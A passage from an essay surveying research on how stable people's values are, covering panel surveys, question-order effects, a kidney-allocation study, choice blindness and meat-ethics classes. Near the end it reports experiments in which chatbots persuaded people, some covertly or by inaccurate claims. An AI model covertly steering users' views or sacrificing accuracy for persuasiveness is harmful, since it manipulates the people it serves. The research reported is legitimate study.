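Kiley and Vaisey take this as evidence that about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, made a lasting change. The number is probably about twice that. Nearly everyone who really changed would have repeated the new answer, but half of them would have been expected to repeat it anyway, so an excess of 18 implies about 37 real changes, which is still only 1.6% of the sample.

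Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change for 40% of the items, including many questions about race, gender and civil liberties. For some other items, such as whether most people can be trusted, only people aged 30 or under showed signs of lasting change. Opinions on gay rights were the clearest exception, with lasting change on all six questions during years when politicians and the public were arguing intensely about the subject. People also made lasting changes in their party affiliation and church attendance, where friends and institutions can help keep a new habit going.

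The method can miss lasting change. Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge that noise makes such change harder to detect, and that their estimate leaves out shifts that move everyone in the same direction. Four years is also a short time. If 1% of people make a lasting change on some question every two years, about one person in seven will have done so after thirty years. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) raises a related objection, that short studies find lasting change to be rare, while longer ones increasingly find it after major life transitions.

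Even so, the results fit the slow decline in the Dutch correlations. An adult who gives a different answer from last time will most likely drift back toward their earlier one.

### How much people expect to change

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) argue in *The End of History Illusion* that Ruth would guess too low if asked how much she expects to change. If they are right, her guess can't replace measuring her values over the years.

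The researchers recruited 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 through the website of a French television programme and asked them to rate the importance of ten of Schwartz's values. Half of the participants also gave the ratings they would have given ten years earlier, and the other half gave the ratings they expected to give ten years later. They compared, for example, the changes that 30-year-olds predicted with the changes that 40-year-olds remembered, since both covered the years from thirty to forty. At every stage of adult life, people predicted less change than those ten years older remembered. The gap was smaller among older people but still present after fifty.

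Christian Jarrett (2013), in *"The End of History Illusion" Illusion*, objected that remembered change is not the same as actual change. The 40-year-olds may have exaggerated how much they had changed. Quoidbach and colleagues compared their results with measured change only for personality. Among 3,808 Americans who took a personality test twice, about ten years apart, the agreement between the two tests was 0.52, where 1 would mean no change. For the French participants, agreement was 0.51 between present and remembered personality, and 0.65 between present and predicted personality. On the face of it, people remember past change accurately and predict too little future change.

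But this comparison has the same problem with noise as the Australian correlations. The Americans took their tests years apart, so noise from two occasions lowered their figure, while the French participants gave both sets of answers in one sitting. If the American test had a reliability of 0.8, the corrected figure would be 0.52 ÷ 0.8 = 0.65, which is what the French participants predicted.

The writer David Berreby reports a different objection from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, that a person can expect to change without being able to say how. Suppose Ruth thinks the importance she gives to tradition will move by a point over ten years, but has no idea in which direction. Her best guess for her future rating is then her present rating. The researchers would record that she predicts no change, although she expects some.

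Asking people directly how much they will change avoids this problem. In *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, Guo and Spina (2019) asked 82 British and 135 Chinese students to rate the change in their values on a seven-point scale. The British students averaged 5.1 for the past ten years and 3.8 for the next ten, while the Chinese students averaged 4.7 for both. The British answers may have been sensible, since these students were about 22 on average and were comparing themselves with who they were at about twelve. The Chinese answers suggest that the illusion, if there is one, is not universal.

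There is better evidence that people misjudge how much personality changes. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) reports that 887 Americans expected personality traits to change less over a lifetime than nearly anything else on a list that included income, health and self-esteem. In data on 166,971 people from four countries, the average level of these traits changed about as much as the other things, and often more. The study was about traits and people in general, so it doesn't show that Ruth would be wrong about her own values. But nobody has shown that she would be right either, and her confidence that she won't change should count for little.

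### Arguments that few people hear

The surveys suggest that most adults keep roughly the same broad priorities for a decade or more, especially after thirty. But Ruth could score the same on all of Schwartz's values and still reverse her view of artificial wombs, because universalism, tradition and self-direction can each support either side.

The surveys also cover only ordinary life, in which people's jobs, families and friends tend to protect their beliefs from serious challenges. Suppose an argument about pregnancy would permanently reverse the view of anyone who heard it, and one adult in a thousand hears it in any two years. Only about three of the 2,875 Australians would have heard it between the two surveys, so it would barely change the correlations.

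## Ask the same question again in another order or on another day

Researchers who follow people for years treat most short-lived changes in people's answers as noise. They can study those changes more closely by asking one person the same question twice within a few days, or by asking two random halves of a group the same questions in different orders. Each order is a very short history, so such experiments come closer than most to comparing two rows of Ruth's table.

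### Communist and American reporters

In 1948, interviewers asked Americans whether the United States should let communist reporters in to gather news for their home countries. They also asked whether a communist country such as Russia should let American reporters in. Some people heard the questions in one order and some in the other. Armstrong gives the results in *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*:

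| Who should be let in? | "Yes" when this question came first | "Yes" when it came second |
|---|---|---|
| Communist reporters | 36% | 73% |
| American reporters | 90% | 66% |

*Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) attributes the shift to a norm of even-handedness. People who hear the question about communist reporters first think about communists and say no, but people who have just said that Russia should admit American reporters notice that it would be unfair to refuse Russian reporters.

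Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and found a considerably smaller effect. Smith (1982), in *Conditional Order Effects*, looked more closely at their data and found that asking about Russian reporters first lowered support for American reporters only among people who opposed letting the Russians in. The comparison is imperfect because the order also affects who opposes the Russians.

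The 1948 figures imply that at least 37% of people's answers depended on the order of the questions, since at most 36% would have admitted communist reporters in both orders and at most 27% would have refused them in both. The true share could be higher, because a few people may have moved the opposite way and cancelled others out. Smith found such opposite shifts in surveys about taxes and about confidence in business.

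Armstrong says that asking what those 37% really thought is a mistake, like asking whether Argentina really won the 1986 World Cup. Argentina took the trophy, but Diego Maradona had scored against England with his hand earlier in the tournament. In Armstrong's view, some people in 1948 were firmly committed to press freedom or to national security, but most were mildly attached to both, and the first question brought one of them to mind more strongly.

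A less radical reading is that the 36% may reflect hasty answers. People who heard about the communists first answered before fairness had come up, and many might have taken their answer back. The interviewers could have checked this by reading both questions aloud before accepting an answer to either. If the order then made no difference, most of the 37% probably had a settled view that the ordinary survey missed.

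Sometimes the order changes what people take a question to mean. Stark and colleagues tested another pair of questions, both about abortion, in 12 countries. In one German sample, 80% said that abortion should be legal for a married woman who wants no more children. Only 60% said so when they were first asked about abortion in the case of a serious birth defect. Support for abortion in the case of a birth defect hardly changed with the order. The effect appeared in every country except Japan.

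People who have just answered a question about birth defects may assume that the next question concerns healthy babies. If so, they are answering a different question, and their values needn't have changed. But when other researchers asked people to explain their answers about the married woman, nobody mentioned birth defects. Her reason may instead look weaker after a more serious one, as a medium weight feels light after a heavy one.

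These are also the more striking cases. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reviews the experiments done by then and reports that many found no effect of order, even for closely related questions. In early tests, the abortion effect seemed to disappear when unrelated questions came between the two. So order can matter a great deal, but the reporter survey doesn't show that a third of people would change their answer to any given question.

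### The same kidney patients, days apart

Experiments on question order compare different people. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) instead asked the same people the same questions up to ten times. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The researchers described each patient by eight features, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, the time on the waiting list and past violent crimes.

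Participants completed up to five sessions of 60 choices each, about two days apart on average. The results cover the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. Six choices came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the features and swapped the patients' sides each time so that participants wouldn't recognise the repeats.

For each repeated choice, they calculated

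response stability = times the participant gave their more common answer ÷ times they faced the choice.

Someone who faced a choice six times and picked patient A five times would score 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. Depending on the choice, an average of 6% to 20% of answers differed from the participant's own more common answer.

The measure makes people look steadier than they are. Someone who answered six times by tossing a coin would score 0.66 on average, because whichever answer came up more often would count as their usual one. Completely random answers would therefore show up as about 34% inconsistency, and 20% is more than half of that.

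Answers were steadiest when one patient was better on seven of the eight features. They were less steady when the features conflicted, as in this pair:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent children | 2 | 4 |
| Years of life gained | 10 | 15 |
| Years on the waiting list | 9 | 7 |
| Weekly working hours after transplant | 40 | 30 |
| Alcoholic drinks a day before diagnosis | 1 | 0 |
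| Past serious crimes | 0 | 2 |
| Weight | Normal | Underweight |
| Chance of rejecting the kidney | 2% | 1% |

Keswani and colleagues also tested whether people's priorities shifted over time. They fitted a simple statistical model to each participant's 60 choices in each session to estimate how much weight that person gave to each feature. They then measured how often the models from two sessions predicted the same choice across 10,000 random pairs of patients, correcting for chance agreement. Agreement tended to be lower when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

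Sixty choices are too few to estimate eight weights precisely, but this error doesn't grow over time, so on its own it would make the models differ as much after two days as after eight. Although the correlation is weak, the decline in agreement suggests that some participants' priorities changed, or at least that the way they made the choices did.

The researchers then divided participants at the median on each kind of stability, which gave four groups.

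| Answers to repeated choices | Models across sessions | People | How they chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few features and relied more and more on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but began by using more features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features and kept changing how much each one counted |

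The group sizes show that the two kinds of instability usually go together. Because the groups are divided at the medians, we can't use their sizes to estimate how many people are stable in absolute terms.

Instability also made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained small neural networks on each participant's choices and tested them on choices not used in training. With one common method, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both ways than for people who were stable in both. When the researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, on everyone's choices together, the gap was only 5 points, but GPT-2 predicted every group worse than the individual networks did.

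Much of that gap was unavoidable. If someone gives their usual answer 80% of the time, even a program with a perfect model of their priorities will be wrong about 20% of the time. However, in the group that was unstable in both ways, the error rate also tended to rise as participants made more choices after the training session, which random slips would not cause. The rise appeared for three of the four sessions that the researchers trained on.

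### How fixed priorities can give changing answers

Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes in people's answers are more than random noise, partly because people changed their answers more often when they found the choice difficult. But people with fixed priorities and some randomness in their answers would show the same pattern.

To see why, suppose Ruth gives each patient a score. Every dependent child adds 0.5 points and every year of life gained adds 0.1, and these weights never change. Under the logistic choice rule, a standard assumption that the researchers also use, her chance of choosing patient A is

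*P*(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*d*)),

where *d* is A's score minus B's.

In one pair, A has two more children than B but would gain five fewer years of life. The gap in their scores is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5, so Ruth chooses A 62% of the time. If someone asks her on two separate days, the chance that she gives different answers (A then B, or B then A) is 2 × 0.62 × 0.38, or 47%.

In another pair, A has four more children and would also gain ten more years, so the gap is 2.0 + 1.0 = 3.0. Ruth chooses A 95% of the time, and her answers on two days differ 9% of the time.

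So Ruth would contradict herself on the first pair almost half the time without any change in her priorities. Even if a researcher asked her about that pair six times, there would be a 15% chance that she would choose B more often than A and a 26% chance of a tie.

The inconsistency that Keswani and colleagues measured fits this rule. If we ignore the small-sample problem, 6% inconsistency corresponds to a gap of about 2.8, and 20% to about 1.4. The greater inconsistency in hard cases therefore doesn't show that anyone's values changed. The falling agreement between sessions and the rising error rates are better evidence of change, though both effects were small or limited to some participants.

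The rule also doesn't specify where the randomness comes from. Ruth may have a definite view about how many years of life a child's dependence is worth, but occasionally misread a number. Or she may have no such view and decide afresh each time, leaning slightly towards children. In both cases she would choose A 62% of the time.

### Arguing for the opposite view

An experiment in Sweden suggests that asking people for their reasons won't separate these cases, though we might expect someone who is guessing to have little to say. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. About half the participants rated general principles, and the rest rated statements about current controversies, such as whether the government should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

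The clipboard was rigged so that when participants turned over the first page, a slip of paper stuck to the back of the board and came off, uncovering statements with the opposite meaning next to the same ratings. Someone who had strongly agreed that email surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted. The researchers asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

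Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one reversal. Three raters, who didn't know the participants' original answers, read the transcripts, and all three agreed that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

People noticed the reversal more often when they had given a strong rating, but even at the ends of the scale they missed about a third of the reversals. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no more likely to notice than anyone else. This failure to notice is called choice blindness.

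Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that half of Swedes have no real opinions on prominent moral issues. They suggest the reversed opinions might have lasted if participants hadn't learned about the trick afterwards. But the researchers told everyone, so the experiment can't show whether people would have returned to their first answers a week later.

The result also has a fairly innocent explanation. A person who sees their own mark next to "agree" has good reason to believe that they agreed, and may then look for the considerations that must have persuaded them. On a difficult question, there are usually some to find. And because the trick deceives people about their own past answers, few would accept it as an admissible history, so it can't remove a verdict from anyone's stable core.

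A person's explanation of a view is weak evidence that they held it before being asked. If Ruth gives a fluent defence of her view on artificial wombs, she may have held that view for years or put the defence together while speaking. There is a hint of this problem in the kidney study. Among participants who finished all five sessions, those with the steadiest answers gave the least accurate account of how much each feature had mattered to them, apparently because they claimed to consider more features than they used. But the difference was only borderline significant, and two other ways of comparing what people said with what they did showed no clear difference.

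### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of standard moral cases influenced philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's. People stopped in a park may never have thought much about surveillance, but moral philosophers have thought about these cases for years, so their verdicts should be harder to move if reflection settles people's verdicts.

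Schwitzgebel and Cushman then looked for conditions that would shrink the effect. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they questioned 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. All of them considered a runaway boxcar that is about to kill five people. In the Switch case, someone can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In Push, someone can stop it by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. In Drop, a lever opens a trapdoor and drops a person into its path.

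Each participant rated Switch and one of the other two cases from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, so people judged it more harshly after rating a push or a drop. Ratings of Push hardly changed, averaging 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second. Of those who saw Switch first, 24% gave Push and Switch the same rating, compared with 45% of those who saw Push first.

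Philosophers shifted about as much as everyone else, and those who said they already had a stable opinion about these cases shifted too. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated their two cases alike when Switch came first and 56% did when it came second, though this group had only 99 people. Half of all participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case. They took about twice as long as the rest, but the order affected them just as much.

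Wording mattered even more than order. Participants chose between two responses to a disaster, such as a nuclear accident expected to kill 600 people. One response would save 200 of them for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Among philosophers, 79% preferred the gamble when the options were described in terms of deaths, compared with 32% when the same options were described in terms of lives saved.

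The psychologist David Mandel has proposed that this is a reasonable response to the wording, because people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have the same effect whenever people read it. But people who had already seen a similar problem in the opposite wording gave answers closer to an even split. Experts on such effects, who would know that the numbers are meant to be exact, were also no less susceptible.

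The evidence that order affects acceptance of general principles is weaker. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means to a good end is worse than killing them as a side effect. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers accepted it after seeing the cases in one order and 46% after seeing them in the other. In the later study, the figures were 59% and 62%, no real difference. The evidence that order affects verdicts on particular cases is stronger, and Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) mentions further studies that confirmed this effect.

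Answering a questionnaire for a minute or two is still very different from working on a problem for years. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say they wouldn't expect Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote one of the classic papers on these cases, to change her verdict depending on the order in which she saw them. But they haven't found a level of expertise at which the order effect gets smaller.

### Noise, construction or poor foresight

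People might give inconsistent answers because they have a settled value but report it unreliably. They might have no answer until someone asks, and then construct one. Or they might know what outcome they want but be bad at predicting which option would bring it about.

Unreliable reporting probably explains most of the changed answers in the kidney study, where a little randomness is enough to change the answer to a close choice. It can't by itself explain the difference between the two groups in the reporter survey. Random slips would be equally common in both question orders, so two large random groups would end up with nearly the same percentage.

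Someone who believes in settled values can add that question order also biases people, but they then have to say which order gives the undistorted answer. Asking about the communist reporters on their own is not clearly neutral, because it leaves out the thought about fairness that changed so many answers. A researcher could check a reported hourly wage against the payroll, but Kalton and Schuman point out that no such outside record exists for an opinion.

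The alternative, which psychologists call preference construction, is that a person builds a verdict on the spot from whichever attachments come to mind, such as to fairness or to national security. This explains why Switch looks worse after Push. It may also explain why the steadier kidney participants used fewer features as they went on, since they could have been working out a policy by applying it. Keswani and colleagues note that the participants could equally have been getting tired.

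If people build their answers from whatever comes to mind, a question that supplies the main considerations should produce steadier answers. Zaller tested this on political issues in *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response* (1990) and found only modest evidence for it. Supplying considerations changed the level of support for a policy in only two of the four areas he examined.

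A longer version of the kidney study could test whether people's answers vary because they are constructing their priorities or because of noise. Researchers could give two random groups the same 300 choices, starting one group with pairs that differ mainly in dependent children and the other with pairs that differ mainly in past crimes. If people have settled priorities, the two groups should give much the same answers by the end. If they construct their priorities, each person should become more consistent, but one group should still care more about children and the other more about crime. Keswani and colleagues shuffled the choices for everyone, so any such differences would have averaged out.

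The commenter zulupineapple attributed messy values in general to poor foresight. That explanation is plausible for the reporter survey, because few Americans in 1948 could have known whether communist reporters would spy or whether Russia would retaliate if the United States refused them. It doesn't work for the boxcar, where people are told exactly who will die, or for the nuclear accident, where both wordings describe the same outcomes.

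Poor foresight may still explain why people answered the kidney questions inconsistently. The participants were members of the public, and most of them probably had little idea what ten extra years with a transplant are like. If poor foresight is the problem, nurses who have spent a year on a transplant ward should answer more consistently than they did before that year, and their answers should converge whichever patients they met first. If each nurse becomes more consistent but their answers still depend on which patients they met first, ignorance of the consequences was not the main reason they had been unsure.

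## See what new arguments and experiences change

A nurse who spends a year on a transplant ward might learn what ten more years with a donated kidney are like, and might also come to care about different things. Researchers have tried to distinguish this kind of learning from a change in values by giving people a new argument, or by questioning them before and after a major life event.

### Three ways a value can change

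Ammann divides value change into three kinds. In replacement, a new value takes the place of an old one on the same matter. Anna eats meat, comes to believe animals matter morally, and becomes a vegetarian. In development, a person gains a value without losing one, as when Bob, who has always valued courage, comes to value compassion too. In refinement, a value becomes more detailed. Clara takes honesty to mean not knowingly saying false things, and later decides it also rules out misleading people with true statements. She could have refined it differently, such as by deciding which white lies are acceptable.

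Ammann thinks such changes are unavoidable, because people with limited minds keep encountering things they have no stance on, many of them brought about by technology. Better contraception raised questions about sex, marriage and the role of women that earlier generations had not faced, and spacesuits raised the question of whether exploring space is worth money that could go to schools. Ammann says that anyone who denies that values change would have to hold that every value a person will ever adopt was already there in latent form.

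But a general value can cover cases its owner has never pictured, as Fred's values covered paperclips. Because people's minds are limited, they will inevitably reach new verdicts, but they may do so by applying values they already held.

Ammann gives the example of a child who finds all violence atrocious. The child may grow into a pacifist who rejects every use of force, or into someone who wants a state strong enough to keep the peace. The early dislike of violence doesn't settle the choice between these views.

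Experiments can test whether adults still have that much room, but the results are easy to misread. Suppose Anna gives up meat after a lecture. One of her values may have changed, or she may only have learned how farms treat chickens. She may be eating meat again within months. Her views on leather and zoos may or may not have changed too. And once she knows how the lecturer persuaded her, she may be glad of it or regret it.

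### An hour on the ethics of meat

*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) describes an experiment close to Anna's case, with 1,332 students in four philosophy courses in California. For one week, about half of the discussion groups covered the ethics of eating meat and the rest covered charitable giving. The meat groups read a ten-page article in which the philosopher James Rachels argues that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the suffering on factory farms. They then discussed it for 50 minutes and could also watch a short film advocating vegetarianism.

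About a week later, 43% of students in the meat groups agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% in the charity groups. The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, about the price of a cheeseburger, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat groups and stayed at 52% in the charity groups. Cokelet and Singer had predicted a fall, while Schwitzgebel had expected no detectable fall. Many students seem to have cut back a little, and only one clearly became vegetarian.

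Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer repeated the experiment with 730 students in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023). Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% before the class to 54% afterwards. Half the students watched graphic footage from factory farms, but their opinions changed no more than those of students who only read and talked. Meat fell from 30% to 23% of purchases, though the researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students. It stayed at about 30% in a comparison group who took none of the courses.

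The students' moral verdict clearly changed, but new facts may have caused the change. Rachels describes the meat industry as well as arguing about it, so some students may have applied an existing concern for animals. Their verdict was also only weakly related to what they ate. In the first study, the correlation between agreeing that factory-farmed meat is unethical and buying meat was −0.13.

The drop in meat purchases lasted at least several weeks in the first study. The pandemic prevented the researchers from collecting a year of data in the second study. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Jalil and colleagues, in which economics classes had a lesson on climate and health. Meat fell from about 58% to 54% of purchases, then gradually returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year.

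There is little evidence on whether the change spread to other views. The meat and charity groups gave similar answers about sex and copyright, but those subjects have little to do with animals, and nobody asked about hunting or leather. The charity lesson may even have backfired, since students who had read Singer's case against spending on luxuries were less inclined to give up luxuries than students who had spent the week on the meat lesson.

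No one asked the students months later whether they were glad to have changed their minds, either. The closest measure was an anonymous pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, offered at the end of the second study's classes. Thirty-nine per cent signed it, but their classmates were in the room.

If students joined the two groups almost at random, the answers of at least 14 in 100 students in the first study depended on which group they had joined. Both lessons were ordinary teaching, which most people would accept as part of an admissible history. So for some students the verdict was open, at least over a week. Someone who believes in settled values can reply that the charity students hadn't heard the argument yet and would have agreed once they had. To test that reply, researchers could give everyone both Rachels's article and an equally good defence of eating meat, in different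 orders, and see whether the groups end up giving the same answers.

The teacher may matter as well as the argument. In the first study, agreement ranged from 27% to 59% depending on who led the discussion, but teachers made no clear difference in the second study.

### Moving people's views on policy

In a deliberative poll, a format devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing papers. The participants then argue in moderated small groups, question experts and answer the survey again. They usually know more afterwards, and many change their minds. But the survey questions are mainly about policies and facts. A voter who comes to support a carbon tax may care more about future generations than before, or may just have learned that the tax would cost less than they feared.

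The largest experiments on conversations with AI have the same limitation, because they measured only policy attitudes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British participants discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Before and after the conversation, they rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100. Opinions moved by about 8 points when the researchers told the models only to be as persuasive as possible, and by nearly 11 when they told the models to supply facts and evidence. Telling the models to recast the argument in terms of the listener's moral values worked less well than telling them only to be persuasive.

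A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the shift in participants' views remained. Facts worked better than moral appeals, so the participants' beliefs about the world probably changed more than their values. Some of the new beliefs were false, because the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This is a reason to doubt that all of these conversations would count as admissible.

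AI systems are now better than skilled people at changing people's minds in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, compared AI with several kinds of human persuader, including elite competitive debaters, on ten British policy questions. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader. When the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the best-prepared debaters disappeared. So the amount of material a person reads in a conversation can affect the view they end up with, even when the question and the side argued are the same.

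People seldom have such conversations in ordinary life. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot for everyday tasks for eight weeks. One group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. This moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, though the researchers measured this immediately afterwards.

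The hidden persuasion failed partly because it seldom happened. The chatbot looked for openings, but 40% of its users never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. If it affected only the other 60%, their average shift was 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.057 standard deviations. That is still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so brief remarks also seem to persuade people much less than a sustained argument does.

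This adds weight to the worry that the long surveys find stable adults partly because few of them ever face a serious argument.

### Conversations about right and wrong

A few recent experiments come closer to testing values. For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), Lyu, Kim and colleagues asked 124 people to judge 20 moral dilemmas. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with a chatbot before judging it again. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that reasoned either from moral rules or from overall consequences. Two weeks after that, everyone judged the dilemmas again, alone.

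Lyu and colleagues used a standard method to separate the two ways of thinking. In some dilemmas, a harmful act would do more good than harm, so concern for consequences favours it and a rule against harming people forbids it. In others, the act would do more harm than good, and both ways of thinking oppose it. Suppose a person decides by consequences with probability *U*. When they don't, they follow the rule with probability *D*, and otherwise they accept the harm. Their chance of rejecting the act is then

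*U* + (1 − *U*) × *D* when it does more harm than good, and

(1 − *U*) × *D* when it does more good than harm.

*U* is the percentage of acts a person rejects among those that do more harm than good, minus the percentage she rejects among the others. *D* is that second percentage divided by 1 − *U*. If Ruth rejects 90% of the acts that do more harm than good and 50% of the others, her *U* is 0.4 and her *D* is 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83.

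In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. A chatbot then tried, without telling them, to lower ratings above the midpoint and raise ratings below it.

In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), two hundred Americans wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas and filled in a questionnaire on Schwartz's values. Before advising on the second of three dilemmas, most of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without recommending anything. The rest read a fixed text written by AI.

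| What the researchers measured | Soon after the conversation | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues: gap between the two groups in rule-based thinking | 0.90 standard deviations | 0.53 after two weeks |
| Lyu and colleagues: gap between the two groups in consequence-based thinking | 0.98 standard deviations | 0.73 after two weeks |
| Teng and colleagues: ratings the chatbot tried to raise | Up 1.25 points | Up 1.48 after two weeks |
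| Teng and colleagues: ratings the chatbot tried to lower | Down 0.50 points | Down 0.67 after two weeks |
| Rahman and colleagues: priority of personal over social values, compared with readers of the fixed text | Up 0.31 to 0.43 points | About zero after the next task |

Only Rahman and colleagues measured broad values, and the shift they found disappeared after one more dilemma, which took people about six minutes. It came mainly from people rating self-enhancement higher, the group of values that includes power and achievement. This fits the idea that people build their answers from whatever is on their minds, so that a talk about someone's career makes ambition seem important until they turn to the next problem.

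Lyu and colleagues' first experiment comes about as close as any to filling two rows of Ruth's table. They randomly assigned each person a chatbot to talk to, and two weeks later the two groups still judged the dilemmas differently. But people had already discussed these same 20 dilemmas, so they may have remembered individual conclusions without adopting a principle.

A second experiment, with 274 people, tested whether the change spread to people's views on 11 public policies, such as mandatory vaccination. Lyu and colleagues report that the rule-based chatbot lowered agreement with ten of them and the other chatbot had no such effect. These are indirect effects, which estimate only the influence that passed through people's rule-based thinking. Such an estimate can differ from zero even when the two groups support a policy equally. It also relies on a link between moral thinking and policy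 views that the researchers observed but didn't create by random assignment.

Despite their paper's title, Teng and colleagues measured verdicts on the particular acts that people had discussed. The change hardly spread even to how severely participants would punish those acts. Noise in the answers might also account for some of the change, because unusually high ratings tend to fall the second time and unusually low ones tend to rise, and the chatbot pushed in those same directions. Ratings of the acts that participants didn't discuss in moral terms stayed level on average, but these included both high and low ratings, whose drifts could cancel out. The researchers say further analyses ruled this explanation out. The apparent growth of the effect over two weeks was not statistically significant.

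### Whether people stand by the change

None of these three teams reports telling people what the chatbot had done and then asking whether they stood by their new answers. The nearest evidence comes from a shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), in which people chose a book and later learned about the sponsored products in the experiment. The share who kept their book then fell by only one to three percentage points.

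Keeping a book is very different from endorsing a change in one's values, and people may stick with a choice just because they made it. After all, many of the people in the Swedish park defended moral views they had never held.

People seem to mind being steered when they know about it beforehand. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), disclosing that a chatbot intended to persuade reduced its effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish what people want their preferences to be from how they want those preferences to form. Ruth might be pleased that she now accepts artificial wombs and still resent the chatbot for leading her to that view without her knowledge. Which ways of changing her mind are legitimate is a further question, but asking her only whether she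 likes her new view would miss any objection to how she came to hold it.

### Migration, parenthood and crises

Studies of major life events have mostly used Schwartz's scales, so they measure values rather than policy views. *Personal Values Before and After Migration* (Lönnqvist, Jasinskaja-Lahti and Verkasalo, 2011) followed people of Finnish descent who moved from Russia to Finland. After the move, the migrants cared more about universalism and security and less about power and achievement. Two years after migration, their values had moved back towards the earlier ones.

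*Value change in men and women entering parenthood* (Lönnqvist, Leikas and Verkasalo, 2018) found that new mothers in Finland shifted towards conservation values. *Changes in Personal Values in Pandemic Times* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2022) found a similar shift among Australians at the start of the Covid pandemic, which had partly reversed by late 2020.

When people's scores for security rise in a pandemic, they may want the same safety as before and mention it more because they are in danger, not because they value it more for its own sake. People usually choose to migrate or have children, so those who do may already have been changing in ways that others were not. These studies also don't show whether people were glad of the change.

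Researchers can avoid the problem of choice by trying to change values deliberately. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 such experiments, which found small to medium effects on the values people reported. The methods included asking participants to think of reasons for a particular value and making them dissatisfied with their own priorities. The effect of one 30-minute exercise was still detectable four weeks later. That is longer than the effect of chatting about a dilemma lasted, but it doesn't show whether a change in Ruth's values would last the rest of her life.

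### Choices that change the person who judges them

Even if researchers asked everyone whether they stood by a change, the answers would be hard to interpret. The philosopher L. A. Paul explains why in *Transformative Experience* (2014). People often make big decisions by imagining how each option would turn out and how much they would value it. Paul argues that this doesn't work for experiences that are unlike anything the person has known and that also change what they care about, as becoming a parent can. Paul's more fanciful example is becoming a vampire. Your friends have all become vampires and say they love it, but they are now judging by a vampire's standards.

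Suppose Ruth is deciding whether to emigrate and join a close-knit parish. At forty-four she prizes her independence and expects to find parish life stifling. If she goes, at fifty-four she will prize belonging and look back on her old life as lonely. She will then have the experience of parish life that she lacks now, but she will judge it by standards she acquired there. If she stays at home, she will probably be content with that too, so her later approval can't show which choice was better.

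Ruth could address her ignorance by asking people who have emigrated, who could tell her a good deal about what the life is like. But if nearly all emigrants are glad they went and nearly all who stayed are glad they stayed, their answers don't tell her which standard to use.

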